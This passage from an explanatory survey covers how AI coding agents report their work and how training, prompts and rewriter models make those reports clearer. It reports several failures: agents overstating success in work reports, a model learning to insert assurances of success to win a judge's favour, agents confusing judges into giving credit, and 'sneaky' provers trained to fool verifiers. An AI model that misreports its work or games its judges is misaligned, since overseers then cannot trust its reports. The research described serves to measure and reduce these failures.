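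The maintainers could reject work for poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. They couldn't cite unclear communication as a reason, and the agents had no chance to explain or revise their work. The study therefore provides strong evidence that tests miss faults in code, but almost none about how well agents report on their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

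In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these developers on GitHub. The share of their proposed changes that were accepted into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, which was not a significant difference (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Five ordinary model upgrades didn't produce a significant rise either.

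The data don't show that Fable 5's dense reports cancelled out its better code. More than 90% of the changes were accepted whichever model people used, which left little room for improvement. Hua suspects that developers mostly gave the agents work that the older model could already do. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers accepted 95% themselves, usually within half an hour. GitHub doesn't record how long they had already spent working out what the agent had done.

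## Training agents both to finish tasks and to communicate

A developer who scores task completion and communication separately can also train for both. Whether improving one requires making the other worse depends on how close the agent already is to the best that training can produce.

### The Pareto frontier

Suppose a developer trains four versions of the overnight agent from one starting model. The table shows the share of payment faults each version repairs and the share of questions about its work that readers can answer from its final report.

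| Version | Faults repaired | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 65% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 90% |
| D | 60% | 40% |

Version D is a poor choice because B does better on both measures. No version beats A, B or C on both. If training could produce no other versions, these three would form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. A developer who has D can improve on both measures by training towards B. Moving from B to A involves a trade-off, because A repairs more faults but writes less useful reports.

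Nobody knows where the frontier lies, because each training run shows only that one combination of task completion and communication quality is possible. If a new reward for clear reports lowers the repair rate from 65% to 60%, the reward may have been badly designed or the run too short, and another method might have made the reports just as clear without that drop. But one model that improves on both measures shows that the old one was not on the frontier.

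Developers usually train for two goals by adding their scores with fixed weights, which can miss good models. With equal weights, A and C each score 120 and B scores 115. B beats A only if clarity counts more than 1.25 times as much as repairs, and beats C only if clarity counts less than 0.875 times as much. No weight meets both conditions, so this developer would never find B, even if B would suit the engineer best. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) states more generally that fixed weights can't reach the parts of a frontier that curve inwards, and proposes changing the weights during training.

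In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) had trouble using fixed weights to train small agents on puzzles. The agents could gather clues themselves or submit an answer for a simulated user to check. When the researchers penalized every submission, the agents bothered the user less but also solved fewer puzzles, and changing the size of the penalty didn't help.

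So they dropped that penalty. They first trained the agents on examples of useful habits, such as revising a hypothesis after a failure and planning around the remaining turns. Then they penalised narrower faults, such as submitting two answers in a row without looking for new information. On one set of puzzles, an agent with 4 billion parameters scored 0.69, compared with 0.53 for an earlier training method, and the share of its actions that involved the user fell from 38% to 21%. The earlier method had evidently left room to improve both measures at once. Without the narrower penalties, the new agent scored slightly higher, at 0.72, but involved the user in 38% of its actions. The penalties therefore reduced user involvement at the expense of a slightly lower score, though both versions scored higher than the earlier agent.

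### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurement of the trade-off between accuracy and clarity, using school mathematics problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they first trained a model only to produce correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging such solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

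The researchers then trained two models together. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had used only about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its first stage of training. The models trained on separate halves of a set of school problems, which the researchers had enlarged with 100,000 synthetic ones. Each round had two steps:

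1. **Train the verifier.** It learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. **Train the prover.** Its instructions tell it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

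A new verifier then also trains on the latest sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Ideally, the helpful prover would always write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no similar model could write a wrong solution that the verifier accepts.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

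$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A helpful prover therefore loses a full point for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average. Under a rule like this, a correct payment repair with a cryptic report could score as badly as a failed one. When the researchers put correctness first, training went worse. They suspect the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

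The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, but OpenAI reports that it improved only half as much as a model trained on correctness alone. A later paper gives the final scores as roughly 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The measure of legibility was how accurately people could judge whether solutions were right. Seventy-five people made almost 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from the end of training about as accurately as those of the starting model. The method therefore kept solutions about as easy to check while accuracy rose, but it didn't make them easier to check. Judging whether a solution is right is also a narrower skill than understanding it.

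Training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth the size of the prover. When the two were the same size, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers caution that better settings might have fixed both problems. Still, the second result fits the suspicion that capable model graders accept shorthand that people can't follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also think they may have overestimated the loss in accuracy, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggest using a separate model for each task.

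### One model to solve, another to explain

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this suggestion. They trained a solver on correct answers alone and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it. It lost reward if it changed the final answer. As before, a sneaky version practised writing convincing wrong solutions. The solver and translator both started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and they solved new school problems with these results:

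| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

The loss in accuracy almost disappeared because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The single model's very low score is weaker evidence against joint training because the model had no room to reason before it wrote its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of the loss. The translated text was shorter and more structured, but they didn't test it on people, so they can't say how much more readers understood.

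For the overnight repair, one agent would fix the payment system, and a translator would turn its command log into a report. Training the translator couldn't make the repair worse, because it wouldn't change the agent doing the repair.

However, the report might stop describing the work accurately. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. A report could meet that standard by correctly stating that the agent fixed the fault, even if it also described a live test the agent never ran.

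Reports often contain unsupported claims even when written by the agent that did the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, the record contradicted or failed to support at least one claim. Transluce's figure for the same collection was 1.8%, but it counted only severe overselling, while Yang, He and colleagues counted any report with even one small unsupported claim.

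Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, and found that 69% overstated success. Resolving a challenged claim took 4.3 further user messages on average and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

The researchers built a detector that could help with training. It has GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the log, using a list of common faults. The detector scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points more than Astra scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector needs access to the log. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict the output of software tools, which learned to insert assurances of success. Its judge gave it higher scores even though its predictions were no more accurate.

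Yang and colleagues tested the detector but did not train an agent with it. A developer could withhold reward whenever the detector finds a false claim, and could train a sneaky reporter to get false claims past the detector, which would show what it misses. That reward would not be enough, because a report that reads only "The work is finished" contains almost nothing for the detector to check. The developer would also have to test whether readers learned what they needed.

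### Rewarding a reply by what follows

If an agent misunderstands a request, explaining the finished work well doesn't correct the mistake. Asking a question first could prevent it, but ordinary preference training can discourage useful questions because it scores only the next reply. For example, asking whether to patch or replace a program's payment code doesn't fix the code by itself, so the question can score poorly even when the answer would lead to a better fix.

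Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\ m_j,\ \text{later turns} \mid g)\right]$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply, $g$ is what the user really wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible continuations. To estimate it, the researchers have a language model play the user for a few more turns, score each resulting conversation and average the scores. The score of one conversation is

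$$R^* = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\ 1) + \text{judge's score}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each token that the user reads or writes. The judge is a language model that rates how engaging and interactive the conversation is. Training favours replies that lead to higher scores.

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes code that also removes common words such as "the", without asking whether the user wants that. The trained model first asks how the program should work. A reward for the immediate result gives both replies zero, because one contains wrong code and the other contains none. A simulation of the next two turns gives the question a much higher score, because the user's answer leads to correct code.

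The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to help simulated users write documents, solve coding problems and do mathematics. The table shows the version they trained furthest on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Version | Documents: match with target text | Coding: success | Mathematics: success | Documents: interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
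| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

Conversations also became shorter. In mathematics, the model wrote about 2,400 tokens per conversation instead of 3,400.

The original model clearly had room to improve at both the task and communication, but the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding communication reduced task performance. To test that, the researchers would have needed a version that also looked ahead but was rewarded only for the task. They did try a task-only reward in the document work, and it produced worse documents, but that reward scored only the next reply.

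Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three versions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their finished document very good, compared with 39% of the original model's users. The version that was merely told to ask questions often asked unnecessary ones, and its users took longer than CollabLLM's.

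CollabLLM also learned to ask too many questions in some situations. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, but also in 28% of the clear cases, up from 10%. People in the study could answer within moments, so needless questions took little of their time.

#### Whether practice with simulated users carries over

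In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the skills an assistant learns with a simulated user help real users. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, varying only the simulated user. Two judge models scored each conversation. Afterwards, 283 people did writing tasks, choosing between two assistants' replies at every turn.

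One copy of the assistant trained with a language model told to act like a user, which is the usual method and the one used for CollabLLM. Its score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Another copy trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages, and people preferred that copy 58.1% of the time.

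This second assistant also gave clearer and more detailed answers on a benchmark of real requests. Its numerical accuracy and code correctness did not change significantly.

The lack of improvement with the role-playing user is a reason to doubt gains measured only with simulated users, including those in the joint-reward experiment by Sun and colleagues. It doesn't overturn CollabLLM's results with people, since Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and a different reward.

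### Improving the instructions instead of the model

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, leave the model unchanged and improve the part of its prompt that governs communication. Their agents start with a vague request and can either ask a question in ordinary text or show the user a form. In the payment example, a form could let the user choose between patching the current code and finishing the new service.

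The researchers give each attempt three scores:

- **Productivity** is success at the task, as measured by each benchmark's own check.
- **Proactivity** is higher when the agent asks fewer questions and needs less sensitive information from the user.
- **Personalization** is higher when the agent respects the simulated user's preferences about how to interact.

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. **Evaluate.** The agent attempts a batch of tasks with its current instructions.
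2. **Evolve.** The same language model reads the scores, the conversations and the full requests, then proposes changes to the instructions.
3. **Mutate.** A program applies the changes.
4. **Select.** The agent repeats the batch. If productivity rises, it also attempts a separate set of validation tasks, and the new instructions become the best so far only if they beat the previous best there too.

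Ma and colleagues ran this procedure in nine combinations of benchmark, agent and simulated user. The new instructions gave the highest productivity in all nine, with one tie. Compared with the original instructions for using both text and forms, both communication scores rose in five cases and fell in two. These three cases show how much the results varied:

| Task and agent | Productivity | Proactivity | Personalization |
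|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation, GPT-5-mini | 0.180 → 0.275 | 0.315 → 0.520 | 0.752 → 0.835 |
| Software repair, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.140 → 0.214 | 0.089 → 0.076 | 0.594 → 0.589 |
| Customer service, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.270 → 0.300 | 0.015 → 0.005 | 0.610 → 0.520 |

The drops in the last two rows don't establish a real trade-off, because the selection step is based only on productivity. It would accept instructions that solved one more task no matter how far the other scores fell. A procedure that also rejected drops in the other scores might have found instructions that improved all three.

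In most of the nine cases, an agent with both text and forms had also been doing worse than one with a single channel, so there was obvious room for improvement. All the users were simulated, and none of the three scores measures whether anyone could understand a final report.

### Training agents to write research reports

Some 2026 projects train agents on the quality of whole reports, but these are research reports, the product the user asked for. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes separate rewards for planning, searching, writing and deciding when to stop, followed by a reward for the finished report. In *O-Researcher* (2026), reports grew steadily longer during training. Its developers suggest that the model learned to include more detail, though adding length is also a known way to raise a judge's score.

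*IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to ask questions before research begins. Of two partly trained versions, the one that asked better questions led to reports that scored 3.1 points higher overall but only 0.8 points higher for readability. Better questions apparently improved the reports' coverage more than their readability.

When an agent works on a repair overnight, the engineer who returns to it needs an account of what the agent did. Rewarding an agent for good research reports doesn't necessarily teach it to give such an account, because a review of payment systems can be well organised and still omit that half the agent's searches failed.

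### When better communication costs performance

The measured costs and gains look contradictory until one checks what each study used for comparison.

| Study | Compared with | Task results | Communication results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Training on correct answers alone | About 20 points lower | People could check solutions about as well as before training |
| Kim and Lee | The solver alone | 0.1 points lower | Not tested with people |
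| Wu and colleagues | The original model | 3.7 to 5.5 points higher | Satisfaction 17.6% higher |
| Suh and colleagues, realistic simulator | The original model | No significant change in numerical accuracy or code correctness | People preferred it 58.1% of the time |
| Ma and colleagues | The original instructions | Higher in eight cases, equal in one | Both scores up in five cases, down in two |

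To measure how much training for communication reduces task performance, researchers need to compare the agent with a version trained just as hard on the task alone. Kirchner and colleagues made this comparison and found a large reduction, while Sun and colleagues found little or no reduction when they made it in the joint-reward experiment.

The most likely reason for the difference is that only some tasks need information from the user. A school mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, so a clearer solution doesn't help it find the answer. Sun and colleagues used vague requests, so a good question could get the agent a missing fact. Ma and colleagues measured how much such facts help by giving agents the complete request for software repairs. DeepSeek-V3.2's productivity rose from 0.135 to 0.387, and GPT-5-mini's from 0.031 to 0.329. Better communication instructions had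 raised DeepSeek's to only 0.214.

A final report comes too late to supply missing facts, so training on it shouldn't be expected to improve task completion in the same way or to do as much harm.

The result also depends on how researchers score communication. An extra question would probably raise CollabLLM's interactivity score, but it would lower the proactivity score that Ma and colleagues use.

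A bad judge can also make agents appear to improve when they haven't. In one of the puzzles that Yao and colleagues used, agents learned to submit long answers that confused the judge model into giving them credit or revealing the solution. With the earlier training method, only about 15% of the reward earned in training carried over to a test with a different judge.

Finally, the effect of a clarity requirement on performance depends on which text it covers. Kirchner and colleagues required the model's working to be easy to check, and DeepSeek's language reward, which slightly lowered performance, also applied to the model's reasoning. If a model can reason freely before it writes to the user, requiring only the message to be clear is less likely to lower its performance.

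A length penalty can favour either shorthand or plain English, depending on which tokens it counts. If it counts only the final report, it penalises 60 tokens of shorthand less than 220 tokens of plain English. CollabLLM's penalty counts what the user reads and writes in the whole conversation. Suppose the engineer has to ask what "R2" means, and her question and the agent's explanation take another 180 tokens. The total for the shorthand is then 240 tokens, more than for the plain report.

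## Instructions, tools and second models that make reports clearer

Most people who build products on a commercial model can't retrain it. They can still change the instructions in its prompt, modify the harness that carries its messages, and have a second model edit its reports before the user reads them.

### Anthropic's readability instruction

For Fable 5, Anthropic gives developers a block of text to add to the model's standing instructions. Suppose the engineer answers the overnight report by telling the agent to refund the 212 customers. Without the added text, the next morning's report might read:

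> 209/212 → ok. 3 → closed card → bounced, now in M2. Idem guard on, recon clean. Need call on M2.

With it, the report might read:

> 209 of the 212 customers now have their money back. The other three refunds failed because those customers closed their cards. Should I pay them by bank transfer instead? I would need you to get their account details. I compared the refunds with the bank's records, and they match.

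If the user has been away, the instruction tells the model to treat its final message as the user's "first look at any of it". It should open with the outcome, then explain the one or two things the agent needs from the user as if they were new. An engineer who reads only the first three sentences of the second report knows what happened and what she has to decide.

The instruction also tells the model that "the vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs", so the agent had to drop "M2", its name for a list of failed refunds. The ban on arrow chains has the useful side effect of making the agent write how two events are related, in this case with "because".

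If the model has to choose between a short report and a clear one, it should choose the clear one. The second report is longer than the first, at 51 words to 18, but it leaves out "Idem guard on", a safeguard against paying anyone twice, because that doesn't affect what the engineer does next. Elsewhere in the guide, Anthropic recommends saving space this way, by dropping details instead of shortening sentences into fragments.

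The instruction should help because it describes a reader who has never come across "M2", which the rest of the prompt probably doesn't do. It also lets the agent keep using shorthand in its working notes between tool calls. Anthropic reports that the instruction reduces the problem but doesn't publish figures.

### How much explicit requirements help

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of similar requirements in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*. Eight models worked on research and business projects for a scripted user, who sent 15 messages over three sessions. Another language model judged each reply, with access only to what the user had seen. It listed the questions a user would need answered to understand the reply, and had to quote a passage answering each one. A reply failed if any question had no answer, if it was in the wrong language, or if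 it didn't respond to the request.

With no instruction about how to write, 54% of the 480 replies failed. The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. It was 70% for replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use. More than half of the invented labels in the failed replies had first appeared in the agent's own files, stored notes or commands. This supports the earlier explanation of how labels like "path B" get from working notes into reports.

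Stating explicit requirements at the point where the model wrote its reply cut the failure rate from 52% to 43% and reduced factual errors and omissions. A notice about the reader did not help. So telling an agent that the engineer hasn't seen its work is probably not enough, and the concrete rules in Anthropic's instruction may matter more than its description of the user.

The judge agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 82% of replies. The annotators rejected 26% of the replies in which the judge found no unanswered question, so it misses some faults.

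A few sentences of instruction can't teach a model to write, so if they make its reports clearer, the model could already write clearly but didn't by default. As further evidence, Jiang and colleagues found that, with the requirements in place, an open-weight model produced at least one usable reply within 16 attempts in almost every situation. Some of those successes may be luck, because an imperfect judge had 16 chances to accept a bad reply. But if some of the attempts are clear, a training reward for clarity can reinforce them. The result doesn't show what made shorthand the default.

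### OpenAI's list of phrases to avoid

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, heavily formatted responses and can repeat the same phrases across sessions. The guide suggests a prompt that bans words such as "delve" and "leverage", conclusions that begin "Bottom Line:", questions the model immediately answers itself, and contrasts of the form "This isn't about X. It's about Y."

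Most of the list concerns mannerisms that annoy readers without confusing them. A confusing message such as "R2 blocked on you" contains none of the banned phrases. The most relevant instruction is to avoid "invented compound labels", such as "exact-head checks" and "editorial-row layouts", and to state the actual relationship with plain verbs and prepositions. This directly addresses the stacked nouns that Clark and colleagues counted. Another suggested prompt asks for plain language over jargon, suited to the level of knowledge that the user's request suggests.

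OpenAI also provides an instruction for reminding the model that a person may read the messages agents send each other, and for requesting proper spaces between words and numbers. These messages may contain spacing and grammar errors. Someone trying to follow a run like Ronacher's would need at least proper spacing. The guide has no measurements of how well any of these prompts work.

Anthropic offers a paragraph for Fable 5.1 that defines "mannered prose" as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. The company says a shorter version, "Please remove all mannered prose", also tends to work.

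### Instructions that fade or backfire

Asking for plain English "won't always work", according to a blogger on slhck.info who changed Claude's default prompt after reading the sentence "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". The blogger sees this compressed style more often when Claude has spent longer reasoning or using tools on its own. These impressions suggest that an instruction becomes less effective during a long job, though nobody has tested this directly in the work described here.

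That would not be surprising, since the instruction is only one paragraph at the top of the prompt while the shorthand below it grows for hours. A harness can compensate by repeating the instruction near the end, where Jiang and colleagues put their requirements. Anthropic already supports such reminders for other purposes. The harness adds a fresh copy after each batch of tool results, and the model reads only the newest one. A developer can also check the text automatically, like the programmer who set up rules to reject "IV".

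Labels can also lose their explanations during compaction, when a model summarises a long conversation. Anthropic suggests instructing Fable 5.1 to keep names and exact wording in the summary, while allowing it to condense its own explanations much further. Asking for a one-line definition of every label would be an easy precaution.

Raising the effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks, is unlikely to produce fuller reports. In its guide to Fable 5.2, Anthropic writes that effort "barely changes how long the model's replies are" and recommends using the prompt to change their length and tone. The guide also has a section called "Make reports easy to follow", for products whose users read reports after long tasks. Anthropic evidently thinks developers may need help making reports clear even with this model, whose clarity its testers praised. Progress updates are a more widespread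 concern. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to guides for nine groups of models and lists updates as a topic in five of them.

An instruction can also make prose worse. According to *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), Fable 5 and Opus 5 packed curt points, like those in a bulleted list, into dense paragraphs. The article partly blames Anthropic's standing instructions, which discouraged bullet points without giving a reason. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the rule and explained that bullets can make a friendly conversation feel impersonal. This diagnosis comes from one commentator, but Anthropic now advises developers to remove or replace old rules against formatting when they use Fable 5.1.

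### Messages during the work

In the basic loop, an agent can't write to the user without ending its turn. Anthropic suggests giving Fable 5 a tool called "send_to_user". The model calls the tool with a message, the harness displays it exactly as written, and the model receives a short acknowledgement and carries on. For example, the agent could send "I'm assuming you want a small fix to the current payment code, not the move to the new service" and start on the fix.

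Fable 5 rarely calls the tool unless the standing instructions tell it to. Anthropic doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that most tools return something the agent needs for the job, such as a file or a test result, while this one returns only an acknowledgement, so training that rewards the finished task would give the model little reason to use it. The suggested instruction reserves the tool for text that the user must read word for word, such as part of the finished work or the answer to a question, and excludes routine narration.

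The acknowledgement shows only that the harness displayed the message. By Clark and Brennan's standard, the agent has no evidence that the engineer read or understood it.

#### Updates that the harness hides

Sometimes a model writes updates that the user never receives. Fable 5.1 puts short notes about what it has found and what it will do next in the same kind of block as its reasoning, and Anthropic's interface returns these blocks empty by default. An engineer could see no updates for minutes while the agent was regularly describing its progress. To fix this, the developer has to request the updates and display each one as a status line.

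Anthropic recommends that developers check this setting before changing the prompt. They should then look for old instructions, such as "hold all findings for the final response", that they wrote for models that gave too many updates. They should ask the model for more updates only after taking both steps.

A harness can also hide command output from the user. The agent might print a list of failed refunds for the engineer to read, but her screen may show only the first few lines. Anthropic suggests reminding the model that only it can see the full output, and that it must put anything the user needs in its reply.

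#### Correcting the agent while it works

An update is more useful if the user can act on it. With GPT-6 Astra, an application can send the model a correction or a new requirement during a turn, which OpenAI calls mid-turn steering. The interface preserves the completed work and includes the new instruction when the model continues. If the engineer replies at ten past eight that she does want the new service, the agent can change direction and keep what it has learned about the fault.

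Astra can also continue working while it waits for a tool to return a result. A developer could build a tool that passes the agent's question to the user and returns her answer whenever it arrives. The agent could then ask early without stopping work.

Steering does little for a user who, like Ronacher, can hardly follow what the agent is doing.

### Rewriting by a second model

When an agent's report is still hard to follow, a second model can rewrite it. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, failures fell from 52% to 43% when the agent itself received the requirements, and to 36% when a second model rewrote its replies to the same requirements. Human annotators who didn't know which replies were rewrites confirmed the improvement.

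Deng's Claudish translator is a simpler rewriter, because it works from the text alone. In *Compile by Training*, Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) describe how they built it. They wrote a specification for turning Claudish into direct English by removing redundant contrasts and structural metaphors while preserving the meaning. They then used larger models to produce examples that fit the specification, and trained a small add-on for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters on those examples. A second add-on translates English into Claudish.

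The web version completed 100,747 requests between 22 August and 2 September 2026. That shows a lot of interest, though some of it was probably curiosity. The researchers have left systematic user studies for later. Deng told the University of Waterloo that he built the translator to make the style easier to see.

The translator receives a passage and returns a plainer one. Given "R2 blocked on you", it could write "R2 is waiting for your decision", but it could not learn from the passage that "R2" means refunds. It also could not add a failed test that the agent never mentioned. If it guessed, the engineer could not tell the guess from a fact.

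Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much agents' reports leave out. They took 37 coding tasks and wrote 4,799 usable questions about what had happened during the work, including failures, decisions and risks. A language model then answered the same questions from different material:

| Material the reader had | Average score |
|---|---|
| A structured summary, about 3,000 characters | 45.2% |
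| All the agent's reports, about 6,600 characters | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal, about 25,500 characters | 73.6% |
| The full record of the work | 92.7% |

A report shouldn't contain everything in the record, so 52% isn't a bad score in itself. But the reports still scored about 36 points lower than the full record on a sample of questions that two models both rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

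A rewriter that has the full record can recover some of what was lost. When Xu and colleagues had reports rewritten from the full record at the same total length, scores rose by about eight points. Most of the loss remained, partly because naming an event does not explain it. In a separate test, merely mentioning a missing detail produced no detectable gain. Adding supporting evidence scored 19 points higher than the mention alone, though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose that evidence. Someone would still need to check the rewritten report against the record.

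The engineer can also ask the agent. The agents that had done the work scored 93.6% on Xu and colleagues' questions. But the engineer has to know what to ask. In one task on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent found that a password change could, under certain conditions, cause a server error on the user's other devices. Its progress reports didn't describe those conditions, so someone who read only the reports would have had no reason to ask about them.
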